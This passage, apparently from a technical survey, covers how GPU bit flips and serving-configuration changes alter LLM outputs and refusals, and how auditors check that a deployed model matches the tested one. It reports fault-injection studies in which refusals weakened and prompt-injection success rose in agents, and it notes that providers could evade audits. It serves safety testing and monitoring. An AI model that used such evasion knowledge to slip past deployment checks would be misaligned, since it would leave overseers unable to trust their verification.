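where E and F are the whole numbers stored in the exponent and fraction bits. The closest BF16 number to 0.2 has E = 124 and F = 77, which gives 0.2002. Flipping one of its bits has these effects:

| Flipped bit | New value |
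|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.1992 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.1377 |
| Sign bit | −0.2002 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.4004 |
| Highest exponent bit | About 6.8 × 10³⁷ |

The highest exponent bit is worth 128, so flipping it in the FP32 value 0.2 raises E from 124 to 252 and multiplies the value by 2¹²⁸, to 6.8 × 10³⁷. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced this flip through a running model in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, and found that later steps carried the huge number forward until the output was wrong. In numbers of 2 or more, the bit is already 1, and flipping it shrinks them almost to zero.

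Other formats limit the damage. FP16 has only five exponent bits, so the worst flip multiplies an ordinary number by 65,536. In an 8-bit integer format, no flip can move a number by more than 128 steps. Huang and colleagues found that models recovered best from flips in quantized integers, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials that flipped bits at random in the 8-bit weights of a very small model, at a rate of 3 in every 10,000. Most trials left its perplexity near normal, but 26 damaged the model severely. Quantization can therefore protect a model from flipped bits even though it sometimes weakens refusals.

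### How researchers inject faults

Natural errors are too rare to study one at a time, so researchers cause errors deliberately, a method called fault injection. They can inject faults at several levels.

| Level | What the researchers change | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | A wire or logic gate in a simulated chip | Far too slow for a whole language model |
| Instruction | A register used by a program on a real GPU | Slow, and the error pattern is an assumption |
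| Tensor | A number in the model's intermediate results | Misses crashes and wrong memory addresses |
| Weight or cache memory | A stored number | Misses errors in the arithmetic itself |

Even at the instruction level, summarising a single passage took trillions of instructions, so Chai and colleagues used only one example per task.

Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) combined levels in *LLM-PRISM*. They simulated defects in a detailed model of Nvidia's H100 chip, recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output, and reproduced such patterns in software while training models. They studied only training. The inference experiments described below use simpler errors, mostly one or two flipped bits.

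### Real defects rarely flip just one bit

The gate-level simulations in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* show how much these simpler errors leave out. Researchers at Nvidia simulated part of a data-centre GPU, held one point in its circuits permanently at 0 or 1, and ran 63 small test programs. The work took over three million simulator hours and produced about 25,000 cases of silent corruption, with about 600 million wrong values in total.

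About 51% of the wrong values were zero. Another 48% were valid numbers with some bits wrong, and fewer than 40% of those had a single flipped bit. An earlier study of ordinary processors found that 72% to 98% were single flips. Only 1% of the wrong values were infinity or "not a number", so a server that checks for these special values would miss nearly all the corruption.

Errors were more common in the low fraction bits than in the exponent. They also came in groups. A fault in the circuits that schedule work often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output from its section of the GPU.

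A study that flips one random bit in one number therefore changes the exponent too often but damages too few numbers. These biases have opposite effects, so its results could overstate or understate the harm from a real defect. It also leaves out most of the errors that produce zeros. However, the 51% may be partly due to the test programs, which wrote their results into memory that started as zeros. If a fault skipped a calculation, the zero stayed, whereas on a busy server the same memory might contain old numbers from another calculation.

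Single flips are a better model of soft errors, but soft errors seem to be much rarer than defects. The simulation also left out intermittent faults, which ByteDance often found.

### Crashes and gibberish

Chai and colleagues flipped random bits in GPU registers while six models of 0.1 to 3.2 billion parameters were running. They did this 4,000 times per model, with one to eight faults in each run. They classed a fault as masked if the output was unchanged, silent if any token differed, and detected if the program crashed or stopped with an error.

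On average, 21.7% of runs with one fault were abnormal, compared with 85.6% of runs with eight. If each fault independently had a 21.7% chance of making a run abnormal, eight would do so in 85.9% of runs, so the increase doesn't mean that the faults make each other worse.

Most of the increase came from crashes, which end a run before it can produce a wrong answer. A single fault usually changed nothing, and most of the faults that did cause trouble caused a crash. Chai and colleagues found 200 silent errors in 18,000 runs with one fault each, or about 1%. Wrong numbers caused 89% of these errors, and wrong memory addresses caused the rest.

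A crash interrupts the service but doesn't give anyone a harmful answer. Gibberish is also fairly safe in a chat, because the user can see that something is wrong. It is more of a problem for agents, which act on the model's output. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two random bits in one weight of a model and then had it carry out tasks with tools. They flipped two bits because error-correcting memory normally repairs a single flipped bit.

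In one benchmark, 1.3% to 11.3% of runs with a fault ended in a "token storm", in which the model repeated one token until it reached the length limit. No agent recovered from this. When a fault led to an invalid tool call, the agent still completed the task in 3.3% to 25.9% of cases, for example by noticing that nothing had changed and trying again. Other faults produced valid but wrong actions, such as an unjustified change to a transaction, which a check of the call's format would not catch.

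### Fluent but wrong answers

Huang and colleagues flipped single bits in the weights or intermediate results of three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters, and measured the models' accuracy on reasoning, maths, code and questions in several languages. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by at most about 4 percentage points on the multiple-choice tasks and 5 points on the maths and coding tasks.

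The effect of a fault depended largely on when it occurred. On a set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was 83.7% without faults. It fell to 79.5% when a calculation went wrong during the first token, but stayed at 83.7% when the error came later, because the first token was the answer. A refusal also depends heavily on its opening words, so an error in the first token could plausibly do the most damage there too, though the study did not test this.

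Huang and colleagues propose generating the first token twice and stopping if the two versions differ. This caught 82.2% of the faults that would have lowered accuracy and added 3.4% to the wait for the first token. The method relies on greedy decoding, and it would miss a permanent defect that caused the same error both times, unless the second attempt ran on another chip.

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, sorted damaged answers by their symptoms. They flipped random bits in the weights of three reasoning models, which they tested on AIME 2024 maths problems, and of several coding models. The rates ranged from one bit in a trillion to one in 10,000. The damaged answers fell into four classes:

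- malformed or endlessly repeated tokens
- a switch to another language
- fluent text with faulty logic
- a reply that stopped too early

The main problem was faulty logic at low error rates and became malformed tokens at high ones. In the coding tests, most damaged answers were fluent at rates up to one flipped bit in a billion, but all of them were gibberish above that rate. One in a billion is about 112 flipped bits in a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights. It is also 100 to 1,000 times the rate the study gives for error-corrected memory in data centres, so gibberish is probably not the typical result of soft errors there.

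The results at the lowest rates are less convincing. At one flipped bit in a trillion, the same model would have an average of 0.1 flipped bits, so about nine runs in ten would have none. Many of the logical errors at that rate must therefore be the model's ordinary mistakes. An operator also couldn't tell from a single wrong answer whether the hardware was at fault.

Huang and colleagues also saw one of their models switch from English to Chinese after a fault. A switch of language is easier to notice, but its cause is no easier to identify, because the software bugs in Claude and Codex described earlier produced similar symptoms without any hardware error.

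### Refusals and harmful actions under random faults

Few studies have tested whether random faults make a model less safe. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, came close to testing refusals. They gave Qwen3-8B a system message that prohibited medical advice and sent it medical questions that it would have answered without that rule. They flipped one bit in the cached copy of the shared prompt and repeated this at 30 random positions, flipping the highest fraction bit in one set of tests and the sign bit in another.

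Flipping the fraction bit changed about 17% of the replies, but only 12 of 2,670 (0.4%) broke the rule. All 12 answered the same two questions. The model began with the required refusal but then gave medical information, for example that redness can be a sign of infection. A scorer that checked only for a refusal at the start would have missed these failures. Changing the batch without any fault also changed 17% of the replies, but none of those broke the rule.

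The rate per reply is low, but 11 of the 30 flips led to at least one violation. A damaged block stays in use for as long as the server keeps it, so the number of bad replies grows with traffic. The flips mostly affected questions that the model sometimes got wrong under ordinary random sampling, so the bad replies look like normal mistakes. Yamamoto and Matsuura therefore recommend checking the cached data instead of the text. In their earlier work, a checksum on each block caught all 120 flips they injected, with no false alarms and almost no loss of speed. Cloudflare's ownership tags would not catch such a flip.

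The same experiment shows why counting changed replies is a poor way to measure harm. Only 2% of the changed answers to programming problems went from right to wrong, compared with 59% for trivia questions. A correct program can be written in many ways, while a different answer to a trivia question is usually wrong. Refusals seem closer to the programming case, because a model can decline a request in many ways.

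Rubey and colleagues measured harmful behaviour in agents. One benchmark tested prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads. Another tested whether the agent would take a harmful action on its own initiative.

| Model | Prompt injection succeeded, without and with a fault | Agent took a harmful action, without and with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.7%, 32.5% | 33.3%, 42.2% |
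| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.6%, 3.0% | 5.6%, 3.4% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 51.3%, 49.7% | 5.6%, 4.5% |

Faults hardly affected prompt injection on average. Harmful actions became 9 percentage points more common in one model and slightly rarer in the other two. The increase could easily be chance, because the rates without a fault could come from as few as 18 runs per model (6 out of 18 is 33.3%). The paper calls for better statistics to separate the effect of faults from ordinary variation.

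Averages over many faults can hide a single bad one. The researchers took one random fault that had led to a successful prompt injection and repeated the whole benchmark with it. The attack success rate rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% in tasks that used the messaging program Slack. Yet the agent completed 58% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 56% before, so a machine can become much less safe and still pass a test of its capabilities. Because the researchers picked this fault for its effect, the result can't be used to estimate how common such faults are.

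*FATCAT* (2026) found that an undamaged Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave 8 or 9 unsafe answers per 100 prompts. Random faults in selected parts of the model raised the average by at most 6 or 7 unsafe answers per 100 prompts. The study had selected the parts that looked most promising for an attack, so faults spread over the whole model would probably have a smaller effect. Deliberately chosen bit flips can damage refusals much more, but they are not evidence of what random faults do.

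These results suggest that most random faults leave refusals intact and that the average safety score of a large service would barely change. This is partly because a fault produces harmful help only if it weakens the refusal and leaves the model able to write a useful answer. The results don't show how often this would happen in commercial services, because the models had at most 30 billion parameters and the faults were artificial changes to stored numbers, without the zeros and widespread errors of the gate-level simulations. Measuring the rate on real hardware would require running the same harmful prompts on chips known to be defective and on healthy ones.

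## Telling whether a served model matches the tested one

A developer can look for the faults described so far by comparing the live service with the configuration that passed the safety evaluation. More access allows a stricter comparison. Someone who controls the machines can replay a request and check that the output is identical bit for bit. Someone who has the weights but runs different machines has to allow for rounding differences. A customer with only an API can collect replies and look for statistical differences.

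### Exact replay

Replay is simplest when each request fixes everything that can affect the numerical results. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe their company's system, in which each request specifies the model, software container, GPU type, driver version, sampling rule and random seed. The operator uses batch-invariant kernels and publishes a signed, encrypted record of the request and reply. Anyone who doubts the reply can have other machines rerun the request and compare the bytes. All correct runs produce the same bytes, so a single correct rerun can expose a wrong reply.

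Few large services work this way, because determinism slows them down. *LLM-42* reduces the slowdown by generating tokens with ordinary fast kernels and then recomputing them in a fixed order. The server releases the tokens that match and generates the rest again. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the overhead is roughly proportional to the share of traffic that needs determinism. An operator could therefore make only a sample of requests replayable, but the check would then miss faults in the other requests.

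Replay can expose constant faults and one-off errors, even a single flipped bit, if someone replays an affected request on sound hardware. It fails if the second machine runs the same faulty software, because both machines then give the same wrong answer. The replay should therefore run on the tested configuration, not on another copy of the deployed one. Replay also misses faults that alter a request before it is recorded. The Claude Code bug of March 2026 deleted the model's reasoning before the request reached the server, so replaying what the server received would have reproduced the original output.

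### How DiFR allows for rounding

On different GPUs or a different serving program, correct replies no longer match bit for bit. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR* (short for "divergence from reference"), measure how far each returned token is from the one a trusted copy of the model would have chosen. The check has five steps:

1. The verifier collects the prompt, the reply, the sampling settings and the random seed.
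2. The verifier runs the prompt and reply together through the trusted copy, which gives the logits at every position in one forward pass.
3. The verifier uses the seed to recreate the sampler's random numbers and works out which token the trusted copy would have picked at each position.
4. Each returned token gets a score of zero if it matches that pick, and a higher score the further it was from winning.
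5. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is above a threshold.

In DiFR, the verifier's trusted copy of the model predicts each token from the provider's preceding tokens. If it generated a new reply instead, the two texts would diverge after the first different token, and later comparisons would mean little. A single pass over finished text also processes tokens three to five times as fast as generating them one by one.

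The shared seed removes most of the remaining freedom. vLLM's sampler draws a random number gᵢ for each possible token from a fixed distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the highest total

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the logit and T the temperature. This gives each token the same probability as the formula in the first section. But anyone who knows the seed also knows every gᵢ, so only errors in the logits can change the pick. If m is the trusted copy's pick and r is the returned token, the score is

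z_m − z_r

up to a maximum that keeps a few extreme values from dominating the average. A token that top-k or top-p should have removed gets the maximum score.

In the Python question, suppose again that the logits are 5 for "To" and 3 for "Sorry" and the temperature is 1. If the random numbers are 0.1 and 2.0, the totals are 5.1 and 5.0. A provider that returns "Sorry" scores only 0.1, which a modest numerical difference could explain. If the random numbers are 1.5 and −0.5, the totals are 6.5 and 2.5. A provider that returns "Sorry" then scores 4, which ordinary rounding is very unlikely to explain.

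### How much honest replies vary

The threshold must exceed the variation between correct setups. Karvonen and colleagues ran three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters on two types of GPU, using one or four GPUs, and collected roughly a million tokens for most setups. On Llama-3.1-8B, 99% of tokens matched the trusted copy in every correct setup. With 4-bit weights, 92% still matched. Even with the wrong seed, 76% matched, because at most positions in ordinary text one token is far more likely than the others.

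*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) found that rounding left more than one possible choice at about 2% of tokens when the seed was fixed. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, about 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens received the most suspicious score possible. If such tokens occur independently, a correct 500-token reply has a 39% chance of containing at least one, so a verifier can't reject a reply because of a single token.

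### What DiFR detects

Karvonen and colleagues measure detection by AUC, the chance that a random faulty batch of tokens scores higher than a random correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B, the hardest of the three models, using a stricter version of AUC that considers only thresholds with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | FP8 cache | Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1 |
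|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The paper's headline figure, an AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, uses the ordinary AUC. The stricter figure is 0.977.

The wrong temperature went undetected because it shifted the scores less than a change of GPU did. When the verifier used the same GPU type, number of GPUs and serving program as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. A simpler measure, the average improbability of the returned tokens, also detected it and needs no seed. But a provider can evade that measure. When Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a 4-bit model until its average matched the original's, the simpler measure detected the model at a rate barely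 above chance, while DiFR still detected it.

Another test simulated a sampler bug that replaced 1% of picks with a random choice from the top 2 or top 32 tokens. DiFR detected both versions on Llama. On Qwen, the average score missed the top-2 version because a few bad tokens barely change the average over thousands of good ones. Setting all but the most extreme 0.01% of scores to zero allowed perfect detection with 10,000 tokens. A verifier who doesn't know what kind of fault to expect should compute several summaries from the same scores.

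A provider willing to do more can send a compressed fingerprint of the model's activations with the reply. With the fingerprint, four tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights and about 16 to detect the FP8 cache. The fingerprint covers the forward pass but not the sampler, so it would miss a fault like the top-k bug in Claude.

In November 2025 the researchers checked five companies that serve Llama-3.1-8B, using 2,000 prompts at a temperature of zero, which requires no seed. Groq's replies were about as close to the original as its advertised precision implied, and Silicon Flow's looked like the FP8 version it advertised. The other three companies' replies differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra, two of the three, used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

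The threshold also depends on what the verifier accepts as harmless. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an operator could deliberately run an FP8 cache and tolerate differences up to the size of those the cache causes. This is convenient for catching large faults but risky for safety, because an FP8 cache alone flipped some of Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals in the experiments described earlier.

DiFR needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. Checking replies at ordinary temperatures also requires the provider's sampling method and seed. A dishonest provider could pass checks at a temperature of zero by serving the correct model only for requests at that temperature. Karvonen and colleagues did not test services that use speculative or constrained decoding.

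Averages work best for a fault that affects all traffic. On Llama, 4-bit weights raised the average score from about 0.00 to 0.04. If only 0.8% of requests reached the 4-bit copy, the overall average would rise by about 0.0003, too little to notice. Testing each reply separately can produce more false alarms than real detections. At the same 0.8% rate, a test that caught every faulty reply and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag 80 faulty replies and 99 good ones out of 10,000. An operator who knows which server produced each reply can separate them, because the false alarms would be spread over all the servers and the faulty replies would cluster on a few.

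### Comparing samples through an API

Most customers can't see the provider's seeds or machines. In 2024, the Model Equality Testing study by Gao and colleagues treated their problem as a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of replies could have come from the same source. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a reference, several times each at a temperature of 1, and counts the positions at which two replies to a prompt have the same token. The distance between the two sources is

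(average match within the reference) + (average match within the API) − 2 × (average match between them)

Suppose two reference replies agree at 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two API replies, but a reference reply and an API reply agree at only 17. The distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. If the sources were identical, it would be about zero. The tester can check whether 6 could be due to chance by shuffling all the replies into two random groups many times and counting how often the distance is at least that large.

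With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test compares the whole range of replies, while a benchmark at a temperature of zero checks only whether the most likely tokens agree.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents an alternative that needs only one API reply per prompt. The tester generates about 100 replies with a local copy of the model and ranks the API's reply among them. If the models match, every rank is equally likely. The queries look like ordinary traffic, so it is harder for a dishonest provider to recognise them and route them to the correct model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists this kind of evasion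 among the attacks an auditor should expect.

### Watching an API over time

A customer without a reference copy can compare a service with its own past. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token, and record the log-probabilities that some services return for the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the test averages them over a number of requests in each period. If aᵢ and bᵢ are token i's averages in two periods and n tokens appear in total, the difference is

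S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

The tester again uses random shuffles to judge whether S could be due to chance. This method detected small, deliberate changes to five open models with an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with this method and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

The researchers monitored 189 services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of the two that declined, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The suspected changes therefore remain unconfirmed, and the method can't distinguish a new model from a new kernel. It also needs log-probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many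 providers, returned them.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) avoids that requirement by using prompts whose most likely first tokens are nearly tied. To find them, the researchers send very short prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keep the prompts that get different first tokens. Even a tiny change to the model can then make it return the same one of those tokens every time. With five such prompts and three replies to each, the method reached an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to a temperature of zero, reached 0.88 at a cost of $67 a year.

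The prompts must produce alternating tokens before the change, and rounding noise is part of the reason they do. A fully deterministic service would always return the same token at a temperature of zero, so the search would find no suitable prompts. The researchers found at least one on 78% of 131 services. They monitored 53 services daily for 23 days and saw lasting changes on eight. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter one.

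Both methods can detect a constant fault that begins during monitoring. If the fault was there from the start, it becomes part of the baseline and never raises an alarm.

### When only some requests go wrong

*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for providers that secretly send part of their traffic to a cheaper model. The tester needs the text the API returns and a local copy of the advertised model. An honest provider's settings, such as temperature or a default system prompt, tend to make all the replies slightly more or less probable under the local copy. A substitute model instead produces some replies that are much more improbable than the rest. The test first finds the temperature at which the batch as a whole looks normal. It then counts the replies that are still too improbable by more than three standard deviations, and compares that count with a threshold based on 16 to 19 honest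 configurations.

An audit of 200 requests cost under $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. On 26 services that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The chance of detection depended heavily on the substitute, as these results for ordinary user settings show:

| Advertised model | Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
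| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from another provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from the developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The paper's adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and the rank test never detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests. The comparison was demanding because both tests had to accept the same wide range of settings an honest provider might use as API-TAIL does. Accepting that range makes API-TAIL less useful for safety, because it treats FP8 weights, higher temperatures and an added system prompt as legitimate, although each can change what a model refuses.

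Much rarer faults can escape simply because a small probe never meets them. Claude's routing error at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Suppose a customer had sent 100 independent requests a day. The chance that none of them went to the wrong server is

0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

so on 45% of days even a perfect test would have had nothing to find. The customer would have needed 373 requests for a 95% chance of meeting the fault once, and one strange reply is weak evidence when replies vary anyway. On only 19% of days would 100 requests have included two or more bad replies.

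The calculation assumes that the router chooses a server independently for each request. Claude's routing was sticky, so 100 messages in one conversation might all have gone to the same server. With perfectly sticky routing, the chance of missing the fault would have been 99.2%. Spreading the probe over many accounts, regions and times makes it more likely to reach a bad server. An operator can send the probe directly to every machine, which finds a constant fault even on a machine that handles little traffic.

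| Method | Access it needs | Constant fault on all traffic | Intermittent fault or one bad machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | Control of the stack | Yes, unless the reference has the same fault | Yes, if someone replays an affected request |
| DiFR | Weights, plus the seed or a temperature of zero | Yes, usually within a few thousand tokens | Weak in overall averages, better with scores for each machine |
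| Two-sample test | API and reference replies | Often, if the change is large enough | Usually no |
| Log-probability or near-tie tracking | API only | Yes, if it begins during monitoring | Usually no |
| API-TAIL | API and weights | Not designed for changes in settings or FP8 | Sometimes, if 5% to 10% of replies come from a different model |

### Different text, different refusals

A mismatch shows that something changed, but the change may not affect safety. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) switched only the software that computes attention, and the text changed on 39% to 55% of prompts. The batching experiments showed that most changes of wording leave the answer the same. The most sensitive trackers can detect a single step of fine-tuning, so installing new GPUs could set off an alarm without changing any refusal. Only a paired test on harmful prompts can show whether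 refusals have changed.

Treating a match as proof of safety is the opposite mistake, and a more dangerous one. In replies to ordinary test prompts, most tokens are much more probable than the alternatives. Refusals can depend on tokens with closer alternatives, and the 4-bit cache that flipped some of Mistral-7B's refusals barely changed its predictions of ordinary text. Harmless prompts may also never reach the classifiers and other safeguards that a service applies to suspicious requests. Verma cites a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues in which switching only the serving program changed the jailbreak success rate by 8.9 percentage points, with the same weights, prompts, precision and hardware.

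The same statistical tests work on harmful prompts, although refusals are short, so a tester needs many of them to collect a few thousand tokens. DiFR's scores could be especially useful at the start of a reply. Suppose the trusted copy starts with "Sorry" and the live service returns "Sure". A large score at that token would point to a fault in the service or a wrong setting. A score near zero would mean the trusted copy had also come close to answering, so the refusal was already fragile before deployment.

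## How far a test result carries over to the deployed system

If some traffic runs on configurations that weren't tested, how much less safe the service is than the test suggested depends on the failure rate in the test, the share of traffic on the untested configurations, and the failure rate there. Testers usually know only the first, so the rates in the worked examples below are illustrative unless a source measured them.

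### What a clean test supports

Suppose a tester sends 3,000 harmful prompts and gets no harmful replies. If each reply has a probability p of being harmful, the chance of a clean run of n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model passes all 3,000 prompts in a test, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same calculation to existing benchmarks. Passing all 520 AdvBench prompts supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 0.57%, or one in 174. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 prompts without a failure.

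Measuring a rare flip rate is just as demanding. At the corrected batching rate of 0.16%, a tester needs about 1,900 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip, and about 9,600 to estimate the rate to within half its true value.

The formula assumes independent trials, but benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model tends to treat them alike. If each template produces m prompts whose results have a correlation of ρ, then n prompts carry roughly as much information as

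n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 prompts count as about 880, and the bound rises to about 0.34%.

It also matters whether the tester counts prompts or replies. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and found at least one harmful reply for four of the prompts. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce a harmful reply. The share of replies that are harmful matters more to users, but it can't be calculated from the published numbers.

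Even a large and careful test bounds the failure rate only for the prompts and configuration it used. Kaur shows that a clean result on one set of prompts puts no limit on the harm rate for another without an assumption that links them, because the failures could all lie in prompts that the test rarely includes. The same applies to configurations. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study tests of dangerous agent capabilities and call the link a transport assumption. They define it as the assumption that success rates in the test are at least as high as those in deployment, and point out that the test doesn't check this.

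### The worst case

One way to supply the missing link is to measure how far apart the two configurations' outputs are. The total variation distance between distributions P and Q is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

with the sum over every possible reply y. If the tested configuration answers the Python question 88% of the time and refuses 12%, and the deployed one answers 85% and refuses 15%, the distance is 0.03. No outcome's probability can differ by more than the distance, whether the outcome is a refusal, a harmful reply or a passed benchmark question. The bound therefore covers safety without anyone having to define it.

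For full replies, however, the bound soon becomes too loose to be useful. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) proves that the distance between two distributions of text is at most the expected sum of the distances at each token. Over 1,000 tokens, a distance of 0.0005 per token allows any outcome's probability to change by up to 0.5, so a harm rate of 0.1% in testing could be as high as 50.1% in deployment. If the limit of 0.0005 holds at every token whatever came before it, the bound tightens to 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.39, which still allows a large change.

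Measured distances are large too. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, served the same small Qwen model with vLLM and SGLang and estimated a total variation distance of 0.586 between the two over 500 tokens. When the researchers rescored the same texts with different batch sizes, the estimate fell to 0.363 or 0.423, so the distance between two serving programs also depends on batch size. They had to replay each text through the normal generation process because the programs' built-in scoring functions follow a different code path and gave biased probabilities.

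A distance of 0.586 includes every change of wording, and most of those are harmless, so it doesn't mean that refusals changed by 58.6 percentage points. If a tester sorts replies into refusals and answers, the distance between the two sets of labels is the change in the refusal rate. Measuring that change directly requires a safety test, but the result is far more useful.

### When only part of the traffic differs

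Many faults affect only some requests, and this allows a tighter calculation. If r₀ is the failure rate on the tested configuration, r₁ the rate on a faulty path, and q the share of requests that take that path, the weighted sum from the first section becomes

r = (1 − q)r₀ + q r₁

Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. The company published no harm rates, so suppose that r₀ is 0.1% and r₁ is 5%. Then

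r = 0.992 × 0.1% + 0.008 × 5% ≈ 0.14%

Broadwater's first approximation is that the expected number of failures equals the failure rate times the number of requests. In a million harmful requests, the fault would raise the number of harmful replies from 1,000 to about 1,392. The 8,000 requests on the faulty path would produce 400 harmful replies, instead of the 8 expected on the tested configuration.

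This rise is very hard to detect in pooled traffic. For a two-sided test with 5% significance and 80% power, the number of prompts needed in each arm is roughly

n = 7.85 × [r₀(1 − r₀) + r(1 − r)] / (r − r₀)²

which comes to about 122,000 before the fault and another 122,000 during it. Nearly 1,000 of the second group would take the faulty path, but the other 121,000 would drown out their results. A tester who sent prompts straight to the faulty path would need only about 160 per arm. During the worst hour, when Anthropic misrouted 16% of requests, about 1,250 per arm would have been enough on the same assumed rates.

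Several small faults are even harder to recognise when they occur at once. The three Claude Code changes of 2026 each affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, and Anthropic reports that together they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation".

The mixture formula also gives a worst case. Since r₁ can't exceed 100%, the overall rate is at most r₀ + q. An operator who can show that 99.2% of traffic runs on the tested configuration can therefore bound the overall failure rate at about 0.9%, without knowing anything about the rest. For long replies, this bound is much tighter than the total variation bound, but it depends on accurate records of which configuration served each request.

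### Tests that use only the changed results

A paired test needs fewer prompts than an unpaired one because it removes the variation between easy and hard prompts. Let b be the number of prompts whose result got worse under the new configuration, and c the number whose result got better. If the change made the model neither safer nor less safe overall, each prompt whose result changed is equally likely to fall in either group. McNemar's test calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as b to c. Prompts with the same result both times don't enter the calculation.

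*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) used a one-sided paired test to check whether altered models lost accuracy on up to 25,282 questions. When Llama-3.1-8B was given an FP8 cache, its accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points. About 2,280 results changed, roughly 1,240 for the worse and 1,040 for the better. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this heavily weighted towards worse results would occur less than once in 50,000 tries. Treating the two runs as separate samples would have more than doubled the standard error and made the loss much harder to distinguish from chance.

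The number of prompts needed for a paired test is about

N = 7.85 × f / d²

where f is the share of results that change and d is the net change. Suppose an operator wants to detect a fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 89%, and 3% of results change in total. A paired test needs about 2,400 prompts, each run under both configurations, while separate samples need about 14,700 prompts per arm.

Scoring mistakes remove much of this advantage. In Kadadekar's batching study, only 17 of 63 apparent flips were real. If the false flips split evenly between the two directions, they add noise but no signal, and the test needs about 3.7 times as many prompts.

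McNemar's test detects a net shift, so it can miss a large number of changes that cancel out. With Mistral-7B's 4-bit cache, described earlier, 23 results got worse and 16 got better. If each change were equally likely to go either way, at least 23 of the 39 would be for the worse about 17% of the time, so the test finds no significant loss of safety. A tester should therefore report b and c as well as the test result. The total number of changes doesn't show whether a model got worse. Kübler and colleagues found that a fully FP8 version of Llama changed 8.7% of results with no loss of accuracy, while the version with the FP8 cache changed only slightly more and did get worse.

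A two-sided test also can't reach 5% significance with fewer than six changed results, even if every change is for the worse. This limits how much pairing helps with the diluted fault in the routing example. Even if only the fault changed any results, the tester would need to send about 20,000 prompts through the pooled service to detect it.

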